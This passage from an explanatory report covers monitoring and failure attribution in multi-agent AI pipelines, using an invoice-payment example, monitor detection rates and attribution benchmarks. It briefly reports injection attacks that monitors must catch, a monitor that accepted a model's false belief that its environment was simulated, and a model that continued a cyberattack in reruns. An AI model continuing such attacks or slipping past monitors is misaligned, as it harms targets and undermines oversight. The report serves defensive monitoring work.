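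Boston and colleagues cite research in which model judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but tended to favour longer answers and to be influenced by the order of the answers. They left judges out of their own experiment because a judge's scores can vary between runs, which would have made the monitors' results harder to interpret. A company should use ordinary code to check any rule it can write as a comparison of two numbers.

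### Which check catches which fault?

The table shows what each check could do on a 1,250-euro invoice. Fault B has no effect until the checker times out, so its column assumes a timeout in every row except the one for the test invoice.

| Check | Catches fault A (cents)? | Catches fault B (timeout)? | Before the money moves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount is a positive number | No | No | Yes |
| Amount matches the purchase order | Yes | No | Yes |
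| Payment needs an approval | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bank statement matches the invoices | Yes | No | No |
| Number of payments matches approvals | No | Yes | No, if run at the end of the day |
| Score on the amount | Yes, if other runs were correct | No | Only if calculated first |
| Score on the checker's time | No | Yes | Only if calculated first |
| Test invoice | Yes | Only if testers delay the checker | Yes, if run before real invoices |
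| Rule on untrusted and private data | No | No | Yes |
| Model that reads the trace | Probably, if it has the amounts | Probably, if it has the rule | Not if it needs the finished trace |

The second and third checks together would catch both faults before payment, and both checks are ordinary code. They are easy to choose here because the faults are already known. A company that didn't know about the faults would have more reason to use the bank statement, which can reveal any wrong amount, whatever caused it.

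### Blocking and reporting

A blocking check can stop an action or hold it until someone has reviewed it. It must be on every route to that action and return a decision before the action happens, as Zhang and colleagues' monitor for harness updates does. A reporting check can work from a copy of the record, so it does not slow the pipeline down. It can also use evidence that exists only after the action, such as the bank statement, but it cannot recover the 125,000 euros.

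Reporting can still prevent later losses. If fault A affects every invoice and an alarm goes off after the first payment, someone can stop the pipeline before it pays the next 200. Delaying payments for a day would also give staff time to cancel some transfers after reading an alarm.

A blocking check can time out. If the payment tool then pays anyway, the company has added another instance of fault B. Blocking the payment instead, in line with *AgentTrust*'s recommendation, may leave suppliers waiting while someone repairs the check.

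Boston and colleagues sort alarms into four levels, adapted from a US military safety standard, that determine how each alarm is handled. An alarm at the most serious level stops automated work and goes to a person at once. At the second level, a person reviews the result before anyone relies on it. At the third, staff examine a sample of the alarms, and at the fourth, software handles them.

In their experiment, the level depended only on which monitor had raised the alarm. In the invoice pipeline, it would also need to depend on the amount. Otherwise an unapproved payment of 12 euros would get the same level as one of 125,000 euros, although only the second calls for an immediate phone call to the bank. A person still needs to look at the small payment within a day or so, because the fault that let it through will also let a large one through.

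## How much does system-level monitoring add, and what does it cost?

Severity levels are meant to save people from reading every finding. Boston and colleagues' eight monitors produced 10,453 findings in 220 runs of the audit system. The researchers had planted the errors in the documents, so they could check whether the monitors reacted to those errors.

### Monitoring a system that was already broken

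The audit system was at an early stage and had two known defects. It recognised the type of each document but didn't pass the type on, so the next component treated bank statements and shipping records as invoices. Another component was supposed to compare each document with others, but it never received the others. The system therefore reported no problems in any run, whether or not the documents contained an error.

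For each of 100 fictional companies, the system processed one clean set of documents and one set with a planted error. For another 20 companies, it processed only a clean set.

| What the monitors compared | Findings | Rated serious | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents within one run | 10,136 | 0 | Other documents read as invoices |
| One run with all the others | 97 | 23 | Unusual timing (74) and incomplete extraction (23) |
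| Documents expected with documents processed | 220 | 220 | Hidden files that the test software had miscounted |

The monitors responded the same way to clean documents and to documents with errors. Boston and colleagues had expected the variation between runs to reveal the errors, but they report that it didn't. They attribute this to the defects masking the errors. A component that reads every document as an invoice sets off the same alarms whatever the documents contain. A defect that affected only some documents, such as very long ones, would hide fewer errors.

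System-level monitoring may still be able to find such errors despite this result. The monitors worked from the audit system's own records, such as how many fields it had filled in and how long each step took. Before the experiment, ordinary software had confirmed that all 100 planted errors were present in the documents. That software had the big advantage of checking known locations, but it didn't depend on the audit system working properly.

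Of the 243 serious findings, 220 came from the miscounted hidden files. The other 23 were runs in which the system had extracted unusually little. If the amount extracted were normally distributed, chance alone would produce about five such runs in 220, so some of the 23 may reflect a real problem. Boston and colleagues attribute them to the missing connections between components, but they don't trace individual findings to a cause.

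They also report a 43-fold reduction in findings that people have to review, from 10,453 to 243. This reduction is weak evidence of how well the sorting worked, because each monitor's severity level was fixed in advance. The monitor that detected the wrong document type rated all its findings as marginal, so they went to automatic tracking with no human review. An employee who read only the serious alarms would have spent most of the time on Apple's hidden files and missed a defect that affected every run.

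The study still supports a more modest claim. One monitor raised about 46 findings in every run, and anyone who looked at that total would have realised that something was systematically wrong. The advice to fix broken connections before looking for subtle errors is also sensible. But the researchers knew about both defects beforehand, and they didn't test whether someone without that knowledge could have diagnosed them. They predict that the monitors will detect individual errors once the defects are gone, which they could test by repairing the system and running the same documents again. Four of the five authors work for Reins AI, a company in this business, so they have a commercial interest in their advice to start monitoring early.

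### Eleven days without an alarm

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a case in which better monitoring would clearly have helped a pipeline that answered questions using retrieved documents. The pipeline's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong material, fell from 0.82 to 0.59, and nobody noticed for 11 days.

The retriever in such a pipeline turns each text into a list of numbers and looks for documents whose numbers are similar to the question's. When the search index was rebuilt, the scaling of these numbers changed, and about 40% of the retrieved documents were irrelevant. The model then used them to write fluent but wrong answers. Every component still passed its health checks, because those checks measured only speed, errors and uptime.

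Paul and Nandy conclude that no single component was broken. This is debatable, because testing the retriever alone on questions with known relevant documents would have revealed the problem. The case is better evidence against health checks that only test whether a component is running. Calculating an F1 score also requires questions with known answers, so a team that ran such questions every morning would probably have noticed the drop within a day.

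This was one of 150 incidents they collected, 97 from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies. They sorted these into 23 failure modes in five categories: retrieval (25%), text generation (21%), tools (19%), orchestration (19%) and data conversion between components (16%). In about half the incidents, the system gave wrong output while passing its checks. These silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

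An incident qualified only if the system had at least two AI components and someone had documented the cause, so the collection can't show what share of all failures are of this kind. The average of 4.2 days is probably too low, because it leaves out silent failures that nobody has found yet.

Paul and Nandy then built a pipeline with six components and planted 23 faults in it, one for each failure mode. They ran each fault 100 times with and without each of five protections.

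| Protection | How it works | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Typed interfaces | Reject data of the wrong type between components | 92% fewer data-conversion failures |
| Circuit breakers | Stop using a component after five failures in 30 seconds | A fault reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 |
| Semantic validators | Test whether a value or answer makes sense | Caught 81% of errors in meaning that had passed format checks |
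| Quality gates | Check, for example, that retrieved documents are relevant | Caught 73% of silent failures |
| Component isolation | Gives each component its own memory and request limits | A fault affected 28% of requests, down from 78% |

The gates and validators are the most relevant to silent failures, and another of the 150 incidents suggests a gate could work in practice. A scheduled job had switched the model that turned documents into numbers, but not the one that did this for questions. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and the pipeline gave bad answers for nine days until a user complained. The gate in the experiment required an average of at least 0.62, so it would have caught the drop.

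The percentages probably overstate how well the protections work, because the protections and the planted faults came from the same list of failure modes. A fault missing from that list would be harder to catch. Paul and Nandy also warn that results from one test pipeline are not guarantees for others.

They also report that combining three or more protections cut the average recovery time by 71%, from 28.7 minutes to 8.4. They call the system without protections a "naive" baseline, since many teams at least retry failed requests. A bigger problem is that the test pipeline recovered within half an hour on average even without protections, while real silent failures took days just to detect, so the experiment seems to have left out detection, the slowest part of recovery. In their workshop slides, Paul and Nandy give 40% as the most that any single protection cut recovery time, but in the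 paper 40% is the largest share of failure modes that one protection addresses.

One of the paper's examples can't have happened as described. Converting data between two programming languages supposedly changed a threshold from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 and made an equality test fail. Computers using standard double-precision arithmetic store both values as the same number. A type check wouldn't have caught the change either, because both values are decimals.

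The most important missing figure for a company considering these protections is the false alarm rate, because a gate that rejected every document would catch 100% of silent failures.

### What an alarm means when faults are rare

Solomon and colleagues do report false alarms for LumiMAS, their system that learns what normal runs look like and flags unusual ones. They simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each application, then measured detection on sets of 200 runs, half of them with a failure. Most of the failures were deliberate attacks. The table gives results for the version that combines the models' text with measurements such as running time.

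| Failure | Failed runs caught | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a web page | 94.2% | 6.0% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's prompt (three attacks) | 84.2% | 23.8% |
| Biased answers | 65.4% | 32.6% |
| Made-up facts | 64.6% | 11.6% |
| False information planted in a database | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Average of the seven tests | 76.8% | 26.7% |

The hidden instructions sent an agent to one web address after another, which made the run look very different from a normal one. False information in a database leaves the steps much the same, and LumiMAS did worse than guessing on that test, flagging good runs more often than failed ones. The text-only version did better, catching 71.2% of failed runs and flagging 28.2% of good ones.

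Half the runs in these tests had failed. Failures should be much rarer in a working product, and when failures are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one run in 1,000 is faulty, and a monitor catches 90% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 runs, it would catch 90 of the 100 faulty ones and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about one in 12, would be correct.

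In general, if π is the share of runs that are faulty, r the share of faulty runs that the monitor catches and f the share of good runs that it flags, then the share of alarms that are true is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When faults are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so the share of alarms that are true depends heavily on the false-alarm rate f. For half of the alarms to be true in this example, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

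| Monitor | Faulty runs caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Two such monitors, alarm only if both agree | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| The same two, but a tenth of their false alarms have a shared cause | 81 | 108 | 43% |
| LumiMAS, at its average rates | 77 | 26,673 | 0.3% |

The second row assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent. The third row shows how much of the benefit is lost if their errors overlap, for example if a busy week before a holiday causes both to flag the same good runs.

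The last row shows more false alarms than LumiMAS would raise in a real deployment. Solomon and colleagues chose its alarm threshold using data in which half the runs had failed. A company could choose a stricter threshold, but would then miss more failures. They also found that having a language model review each flagged run removed about 60% of the false alarms, which would still leave more than 10,000 in this example.

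A monitor can be worth running even if most of its alarms are false. If the invoice company spends 10 euros reviewing each alarm, the 1,089 alarms from the first monitor cost 10,890 euros, or 121 euros for each faulty run caught. That is worth paying if a typical fault makes the company overpay a supplier by thousands of euros, but not if it misspells a name in a message.

The calculation also assumes that faults are isolated. If the company pays 400 invoices a day, the first monitor normally raises about four alarms a day. If someone changes the extractor to return amounts in cents, the monitor raises about 360, and staff can tell that something has broken without checking which alarms are true. Even LumiMAS, at its average rates, would go from about 107 alarms a day to 307. A mediocre monitor can therefore be good at detecting a fault that affects every run, even if it is nearly useless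 for finding one bad run among a thousand.

### Delay, computing cost and privacy

Checks made of ordinary code add little delay. In Paul and Nandy's pipeline, a circuit breaker added less than 2 milliseconds to a request, and a typed interface added 5 to 15 milliseconds at each connection. A semantic validator added 80 to 150 milliseconds. The quality gates added a median of 120 milliseconds, most of it spent checking answers against the retrieved documents. Isolating the components raised peak memory use by 18%.

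LumiMAS took an average of 0.057 seconds to reach a decision, while the fastest language-model judge in Solomon and colleagues' comparison took 8.4 seconds. The simpler judge used about 2,200 to 6,600 tokens, depending on the application. If those figures are per run, judging 100,000 runs would take about 220 million to 660 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' monitor for harness updates was even slower, taking 20 to 33 seconds per task.

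How much a delay matters depends on the product. A supplier who waits weeks for a payment will not notice eight more seconds, but someone chatting with a customer-service agent will. Where speed matters, Paul and Nandy suggest running the quality gates in the background, but the gates could then no longer stop a bad answer.

A company can also save money by sending only a sample of runs to an expensive judge. If it sends one run in ten, it misses at least 90% of isolated faults but will still notice quickly when every payment is wrong.

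Monitoring also creates a privacy risk, which is harder to measure than delay. A monitor that compares amounts, accounts and messages needs a copy of them, and many monitoring products send that copy to another company's servers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, ten of which named privacy or control over data as an obstacle to monitoring. The review lists detecting changes without exposing individual records as an open problem. The invoice company could avoid much of the risk by comparing the amounts on its own computers and sending only "match" or "no match" to an outside service.

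### People who stop reading alarms

A true alarm helps only if somebody acts on it. Suppose an employee has learned that 11 out of 12 alarms are false and now dismisses 30% of the true ones without checking them properly. The monitor still detects 90 out of 100 faulty runs, but the company stops only 63. Engineers call this alert fatigue. Of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 15 reported badly chosen thresholds or poor alerts as a problem. According to the review, adding monitors or making them more sensitive often creates more work for people without improving their response.

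For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 people who build or run machine-learning systems in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online shopping. Most of these systems make predictions, such as detecting fraud, so some findings may not apply to pipelines of language models.

Members of two groups complained that extensive monitoring produced many false alarms. One team dealt with this by reacting only when several measures changed together, such as a rise in missing values along with a shift in predictions. The team said that this gave a much cleaner signal. The pair of monitors in the table is based on the same idea.

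But four groups said they had too little monitoring where parts of the system connected, particularly where one team's work ended and another's began. Without monitoring there, they could detect a change in the predictions but not tell whether it came from a serious upstream fault or something harmless. More coverage would bring more false alarms but also make the true ones easier to interpret, so counting alarms isn't a good way to decide how much monitoring is enough.

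In one case, a filter had been discarding a quarter of a team's data, and the team thought it took a few months for anyone to notice. Counting rows before and after the filter would have shown the loss, but an automatic alert would have needed a low enough threshold. Khurana's monitor for data pipelines gives its first warning at a loss of 30%, so it would not have flagged this loss.

Some teams relied on people outside engineering to notice mistakes. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. This requires no setup and works when errors are obvious to the people who see them. In the invoice pipeline, the employee reads only that the company has paid the invoice, so an error would not be obvious.

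Three groups also reported that acting on a prediction can hide whether it was right. If a bank blocks a payment that looks fraudulent, it may never learn whether the payment was genuine. Two of the groups left a small share of cases alone to see what happened, but for others the law or the possible losses ruled that out. A company that blocks suspicious invoices can measure its false alarms more easily by asking the supplier.

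### The monitor as one more component

A monitor is software too, so adding one gives the pipeline another part that can fail, as several cases show. The 67 automated checks in Wu's personal assistant ran empty commands for months, and nobody noticed because a check that does nothing looks the same as one that has found no faults. The miscounted files in the audit experiment caused a false alarm in every run.

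A monitor built on a language model can also share the weaknesses of the model it watches. When Anthropic reviewed the records of its cybersecurity incidents, one of its monitors largely accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that its environment was simulated. Monitoring may also be getting more difficult. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

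Protections can also create new interaction faults. A tripped circuit breaker returns a substitute response for 30 seconds. If the invoice company put one on the checker and the orchestrator treated the substitute as approval, the breaker would recreate fault B. Monitors also need maintenance. A threshold that suited last year's invoices may be wrong after the company takes on larger suppliers, and LumiMAS needs retraining when developers replace a tool. Retraining took less than five minutes on a graphics processor, so most of the work is noticing that it is needed. If the new training data contains an undetected fault, the monitor may learn to treat that fault as normal.

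Designers can make the monitor as different as possible from what it monitors, for example by using ordinary code to check a language model's work. The code can still have bugs, but it probably won't share the model's weaknesses. However, it catches only violations of rules that somebody thought to write.

Another reply is to test the monitor by deliberately planting faults (fault injection). The invoice company could make a copy of the pipeline return cents, then delay the checker, then do both at once, checking each time that an alarm goes off. This would quickly expose a monitor that had stopped working. Naveed and colleagues recommend such tests for monitoring in general, including tests with faults in several parts of the system. Most of the experiments described here don't combine faults. Paul and Nandy planted one fault at a time, so their results provide little evidence about failures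 that need two.

Passing a small test is also weak evidence that a monitor rarely misses faults. A monitor that catches all 30 planted faults could still miss as many as 10% of faults like them. When there are no misses, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that a monitor misses no more than 1% takes about 300 tests without a miss. Even then, the result applies only to faults that resemble the planted ones, and Paul and Nandy cite a survey of 160 papers that found differences between simulated and real failures.

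The most direct response is to simplify the pipeline so that there is less to monitor. If suppliers sent electronic invoices with the amount and currency in labelled fields, the company wouldn't need a model to read them. If ordinary code ran the steps in a fixed order and paid only after receiving the words "within the limit", a timeout could not count as approval. Each change removes a fault and the need for an alarm about it. The changes also make the pipeline somewhat less flexible, since a person would have to type in the amount when a supplier still posts paper invoices.

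### The comparison that is missing

To measure how much system-level monitoring adds, researchers would have to score the same faulty runs three times, using boundary filters alone, checks on each component alone, and monitoring of the whole system. None of the three main studies in this section does this. Boston and colleagues compared clean runs with faulty ones, and Paul and Nandy compared a pipeline with and without each protection.

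Solomon and colleagues come closest to measuring what system-level monitoring adds. They compare LumiMAS, which looks at the whole run, with language-model judges that read each agent's input and output separately. LumiMAS caught 64.6% of runs with made-up facts, compared with 21.2% for the simpler judge, but it also flagged more good runs (11.6% against 6.4%). The simpler judge did better on both measures for biased answers, catching 92.6% of them and flagging 11.2% of good runs. However, LumiMAS uses an autoencoder instead of a language-model judge, so these results can't separate the benefit of observing the whole run from the effect of changing the method. Verma and colleagues tested text checks and tool-call checks on the same scenarios, but included only scenarios with actions that were unsafe in themselves.

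Evidence from working products is rarer still. Of the 78 approaches and tools in the review by Naveed and colleagues, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had been tested on stored data or in controlled settings, and only nine had been evaluated in live use. The review divides a system into five layers, from data preparation to business effects, and no source covered all five. Of the 50 sources on generative AI, 33 were tool websites. One company cites more than 4,000 teams that use its product, but adoption is not evidence that the product detects faults.

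A fair comparison would give every set-up the same false-alarm rate, because any monitor can catch more faults by flagging more runs. It would also include a mixture of faults. If researchers tested only the cents error and the ignored timeout, whole-system monitoring would easily do best, since neither fault appears at the boundary. They could balance the test by adding requests for help with forging an invoice, which boundary filters are good at catching, and an extractor that misreads amounts even when tested by itself, which component checks are good at catching.

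## Can the cause of a system-level failure be located?

To decide what to repair after an alarm, somebody has to find the component, step or combination that caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution. When two faults were both necessary for the failure, people can disagree about which one is "the cause", even with a complete record of the run.

### Dividing the blame for one overpayment

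In the worst of the four invoice runs, the extractor returned the amount in cents instead of euros (fault A) and the orchestrator treated the checker's timeout as approval (fault B), so the company paid 125,000 euros instead of 1,250. Repairing either fault would have prevented the overpayment.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly, is one way to divide the overpayment among the faults. Each fault's share is the rise in the overpayment when that fault is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the faults one at a time, starting with none.

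| Order | Overpayment added by A | Overpayment added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 euros | 123,750 euros |
| B, then A | 123,750 euros | 0 euros |
| Average | 61,875 euros | 61,875 euros |

Each fault gets half the responsibility. In general, with n faults, the share of fault i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S of the other faults, |S| is the number of faults in S, and v(S) is the loss when only those faults are present.

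How the blame is divided depends on what the company counts as the loss and which causes an investigator lists. If the loss is the overpayment on the 80-euro invoice paid as 8,000, fault A gets all the blame because it alone caused the overpayment. If the company is worried about unchecked payments instead of wrong amounts, fault B gets all the blame. If an investigator lists the timeout as a separate cause, A, B and the timeout get a third each.

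*RGDT-Bench* (2026) splits blame for errors in models' reasoning about rules equally among the things that went wrong. Doing the same for every system failure would be simpler, but it can blame a fault that had no effect. If the checker also timed out on the 80-euro invoice, an equal split would put half the blame on fault B, which made no difference to the amount.

Even a fair division of blame doesn't show how many faults need repair. Suppose the checker's limit is mistakenly set to 100,000 euros, and the orchestrator ignores the checker's answers anyway. A 40,000-euro invoice then goes out without a manager's approval. Either fault alone would have let the invoice through, so the Shapley value again assigns each half the blame, but this time both must be repaired to stop it.

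### Blaming a single step

Most research on AI pipelines treats each failure as having a single cause. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) criticise this assumption because real failures often have several causes that affect one another.

Published rules for assigning blame also differ. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and blames the earliest decisive mistake. Faults A and B are both decisive, so under this rule the extractor is at fault because it ran first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blames the step at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was responsible for catching a mistake and didn't, it blames that component. Under this rule the orchestrator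 is at fault, because it could still have held the payment when the checker failed to answer.

The earliest fault may not be the best one to correct. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find the missing character in a short computer program. At step 8, one agent brought back incomplete definitions from the web. At step 9, the orchestrator passed them on without checking them, and at step 12 another agent made up a solution. Wang and colleagues conclude that correcting step 12 would have helped most, and that correcting step 8 or 9 alone would not have been enough. They didn't rerun the agents, so their evidence is a language model's estimate of what would have happened.

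In the invoice pipeline, repairing fault A corrects the amounts, but the next timeout will still let an unchecked payment through. Repairing fault B protects the company against any large error in the amount, including a misread digit, but not against the cents error on a small invoice. The company needs both repairs, but an investigator who stops at the first faulty step will recommend only one.

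A step in the trace may also be far from where the fault began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) distinguishes a fault's origin from its activation, the first visible deviation and the later symptoms. A timeout activated Fault B, but the fault originated in code that someone may have written months earlier, and no trace of that day's run includes that code being written.

### SETA: comparing a run with a disturbed copy

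SETA, the method that Chowdhury and D'Souza published in January 2026, looks for weak components without needing to know the right answers.

1. Run the system on an input, such as a photograph, and record what each component receives and produces.
2. Disturb the input, for example by adding artificial fog, and run the system again.
3. Match each component in the first trace with the same component in the second.
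4. Test whether the two outputs are related as they should be. A classifier should give the same label both times. An object detector should report no new objects, and its boxes around the old ones should barely move.
5. Count how often each component fails its test.

Let Zᵢ be 1 if component i breaks any of its expected relations in a test, and 0 otherwise. SETA treats the whole system as having failed if any component does so. The failure-contribution score is

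FCᵢ = (system failures in which Zᵢ = 1) / (all system failures),

and dividing by the total gives each component's share of the blame:

αᵢ = FCᵢ / (FC₁ + FC₂ + … + FCₘ).

Suppose 50 disturbed invoices produce a system failure. The extractor breaks its relation in 40 of them and the checker breaks its own in 20, including ten where both break. Their scores are therefore 0.8 and 0.4, so the extractor gets two-thirds of the blame and the checker one-third.

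Chowdhury and D'Souza tested SETA on a vision system for a railway maintenance vehicle. A detector finds objects near the track and sends some of them to one of five classifiers, such as one that reads speed limit signs. They added effects such as snow, blur and noise to pictures from a public collection of views from trains, and used only two of the five classifiers. The table shows the published shares for four of the ten effects, with their sums added.

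| Effect | Detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.05 |

Components that never run get a share of zero, so by the formula every row should add up to 1. But across all ten effects, the sums range from 0.10 to 1.05. The published numbers may be ordinary failure rates, which needn't add up to 1, rather than shares of blame.

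The detector had the highest number for every effect. That is plausible, but the detector also has more relations to break than a classifier, which has only one. Nobody planted a known fault in the railway system, so the test can't show whether SETA identified the right component.

A separate test on three independent image classifiers did have known answers. SETA estimated each classifier's accuracy to within two percentage points. Chowdhury and D'Souza write that SETA also identified the least accurate classifier, but their table shows that another was slightly less accurate, at 79.84% against 80.00%.

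The SETA paper states that the method measures association, not cause. Part of the association is built in, because the system counts as failing whenever a component breaks its relation, even if the final output is fine. The method can also implicate a component that was only affected by another component's failure. If fog hides a speed sign from the detector, the speed-sign classifier never runs, and SETA counts that absence against the classifier.

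SETA would probably miss the cents error. If the extractor returns 125,000 for both the original invoice and a slightly blurred copy, the two outputs agree. The method is better suited to finding components whose outputs change when the input changes slightly than components that are consistently wrong.

### Asking a model who failed, and when

Another approach is to give a language model the record of a failed run and ask it to find the mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the first well-known test of this, called Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 systems of cooperating agents. Most of the tasks were questions that required research on the web or in files. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. Each was unsure of 15–30% of their own labels, which they settled by discussion.

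GPT-4o searched for the mistake in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. The best average scores were 53.5% for naming the agent responsible and 14.2% for naming the step, while random choices would score about 21% and 12%.

Those two best scores came from different methods. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent, and reading one step at a time was best for finding the step. On logs of more than about 90 steps, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy in finding the step. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not consistently better than GPT-4o. All of these models are now old, so the scores are a baseline and don't measure what AI can do today.

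Even weak attributions can be useful when combined across many failures. In the 58 logs from one hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. That might be enough for a company deciding which component to improve first, but someone investigating a single payment of 125,000 euros would need more.

The labels can also make an early mistake look decisive even if a separate, later mistake would still have ruined the run. This is because, under the formal definition, investigators imagine correcting one step and assume that later steps adjust "to ensure correctness". *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the system runs again from the corrected step and may still fail.

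### What fuller records add

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from such a log. For example, if an agent gives a wrong date, the log may not show whether the agent misread its source or received the wrong source.

They therefore collected 220 failed runs from three systems, recording each component's inputs, outputs and settings, along with an environment for rerunning the system. The next table shows how a model's accuracy changed when it had less of the record to search.

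| Record available | Agent named correctly | Step named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Everything except settings and other background | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

The paper reports this as an improvement of up to 76%, which is the relative increase in the figure for the step, from 17% to 30%. The gain is still large, and it shows what a company can lose by keeping the default trace settings, which leave out prompts.

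Letting the model rerun parts of the system raised the scores only slightly, to 66.7% for identifying the agent and 33.3% for identifying the step. In these tests the model also had the correct answer to the task. Without it, the best scores fell to 60.6% and 27.6%.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one of the three systems, Magentic-One, whose agents often explore and change their plans. The model identified 8% of the responsible steps that occurred in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. A bad plan may look reasonable until much later, when a search fails and leaves obvious evidence.

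### More than one right answer

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that demanding a single cause for a failure is often a mistake. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one.

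In one example, an analyst expects the agents to start by searching the web and blames an early step for not doing so. Another thinks starting with code is fine and blames a later step. Both can explain their choice. Some of the single votes may be mistakes, however, and three experts are too few to tell mistakes from real differences of opinion.

MP-Bench therefore scores a ranked list. A model earns more credit for a step if it places that step near the top and if several experts marked it. Dividing the total credit by the credit for a perfect list gives a score from 0 to 1, called nDCG. The scores in the table are based on the top five steps.

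| Attribution by | Hand-built systems | Automatically built systems |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked three times | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Best mix of three models, each asked once | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The runs from hand-built systems were about four times as long, which probably explains much of the gap between the columns. Mixing models from different developers helped because their answers differed more than repeated answers from one model did.

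In and colleagues conclude that earlier low scores came from benchmark design rather than a lack of ability in the models. Their evidence supports part of this. If two experts can reasonably name different steps, a test that accepts only one will mark some good answers wrong. But a ranking score of 0.79 can't be compared with an accuracy of 14.2%, and they also used newer models and combined several attempts. Scoring the same answers with both methods would show how much of the improvement comes from the scoring.

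### Newer scores on the older test

Methods have also improved under the original rules. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present DuoTrace, which uses a neural network trained on successful runs to pick out the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed run. A language model then reads only those steps and their neighbours. With the best combination of methods, DuoTrace identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of the Who&When cases and the responsible step in 50.0%.

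A newer model alone was not enough. GPT-5, prompted directly, scored 44.6% and 16.3% in the same comparison, and adding DuoTrace raised those scores to 62.5% and 29.9%. Long runs remain difficult, since even the best combination found only 31.0% of the steps in the hand-built system's logs. ReCast, published in October 2026, instead analyses a model's internal activity as it reads the trace. Jin and colleagues report that its top choice was right more often than that of any rival they tested on four benchmarks.

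High scores on these tests warrant some caution. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found problems in three other benchmarks. One contained cues that could reveal the labelled step, another ranked a different method best depending on the mix of failures it included, and the third used a lenient measure. A method that has learned cues like those in the first benchmark may do much worse on a company's own traces.

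### Running it again with one change

The most direct way to test whether a component caused a failure is to restore the state just before its step, replace its output with a correct one, and let the later components run as usual. If the failure disappears, the original output was probably necessary for it.

The invoice company could do this with four replays, using a fake bank and making the checker time out each time.

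| What the investigator changes | Fake bank pays | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 125,000 euros | The replay reproduces the failure |
| The extractor's output, to 1,250 | 1,250 euros | Fault A was necessary |
| The orchestrator's decision, to wait for approval | Nothing | Fault B was necessary |
| Both | Nothing | The correct payment is waiting for a check |

These replays show that the overpayment required both faults, which a ranking of suspicious steps can't establish. They also provide the losses needed for the Shapley calculation.

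The results would be this clear only if the components behaved the same way every time. Jin and colleagues point out that random decisions by agents can produce very different traces for the same task. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, a model that had stopped its attack usually continued it in reruns. If a failed task would succeed in 40% of reruns with no change, one successful replay is weak evidence that a correction worked. If the correction raised that rate to 70%, an investigator would need roughly 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

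The outside world may also have changed since the failure. A web page may have new contents, and a checker that was overloaded may now respond promptly. If the investigator did not recreate the timeout, the overpayment would disappear in every replay, and any repair would look successful. Saved replies from outside services solve part of this problem, but an agent that takes a new path may request a page that nobody saved. Actions such as payments and emails need harmless substitutes, which may behave differently from the real services.

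The number of reruns also grows quickly. Testing each step of a 20-step run 40 times takes 800 partial reruns. If either of two faults is enough to cause the failure, correcting only one doesn't prevent it, so the investigator has to try correcting pairs of steps. A 20-step run has 190 pairs, and testing each pair 40 times would take 7,600 partial reruns.

Wang and colleagues ask a model to predict the effect of each correction instead of rerunning the system. Adding these predictions raised their average accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure from 30.05% to 32.74%, but increased the time to analyze each failure from 32 seconds to 300. A predicted result is weaker evidence than a real one, because the prediction may be wrong about how the other components would respond.

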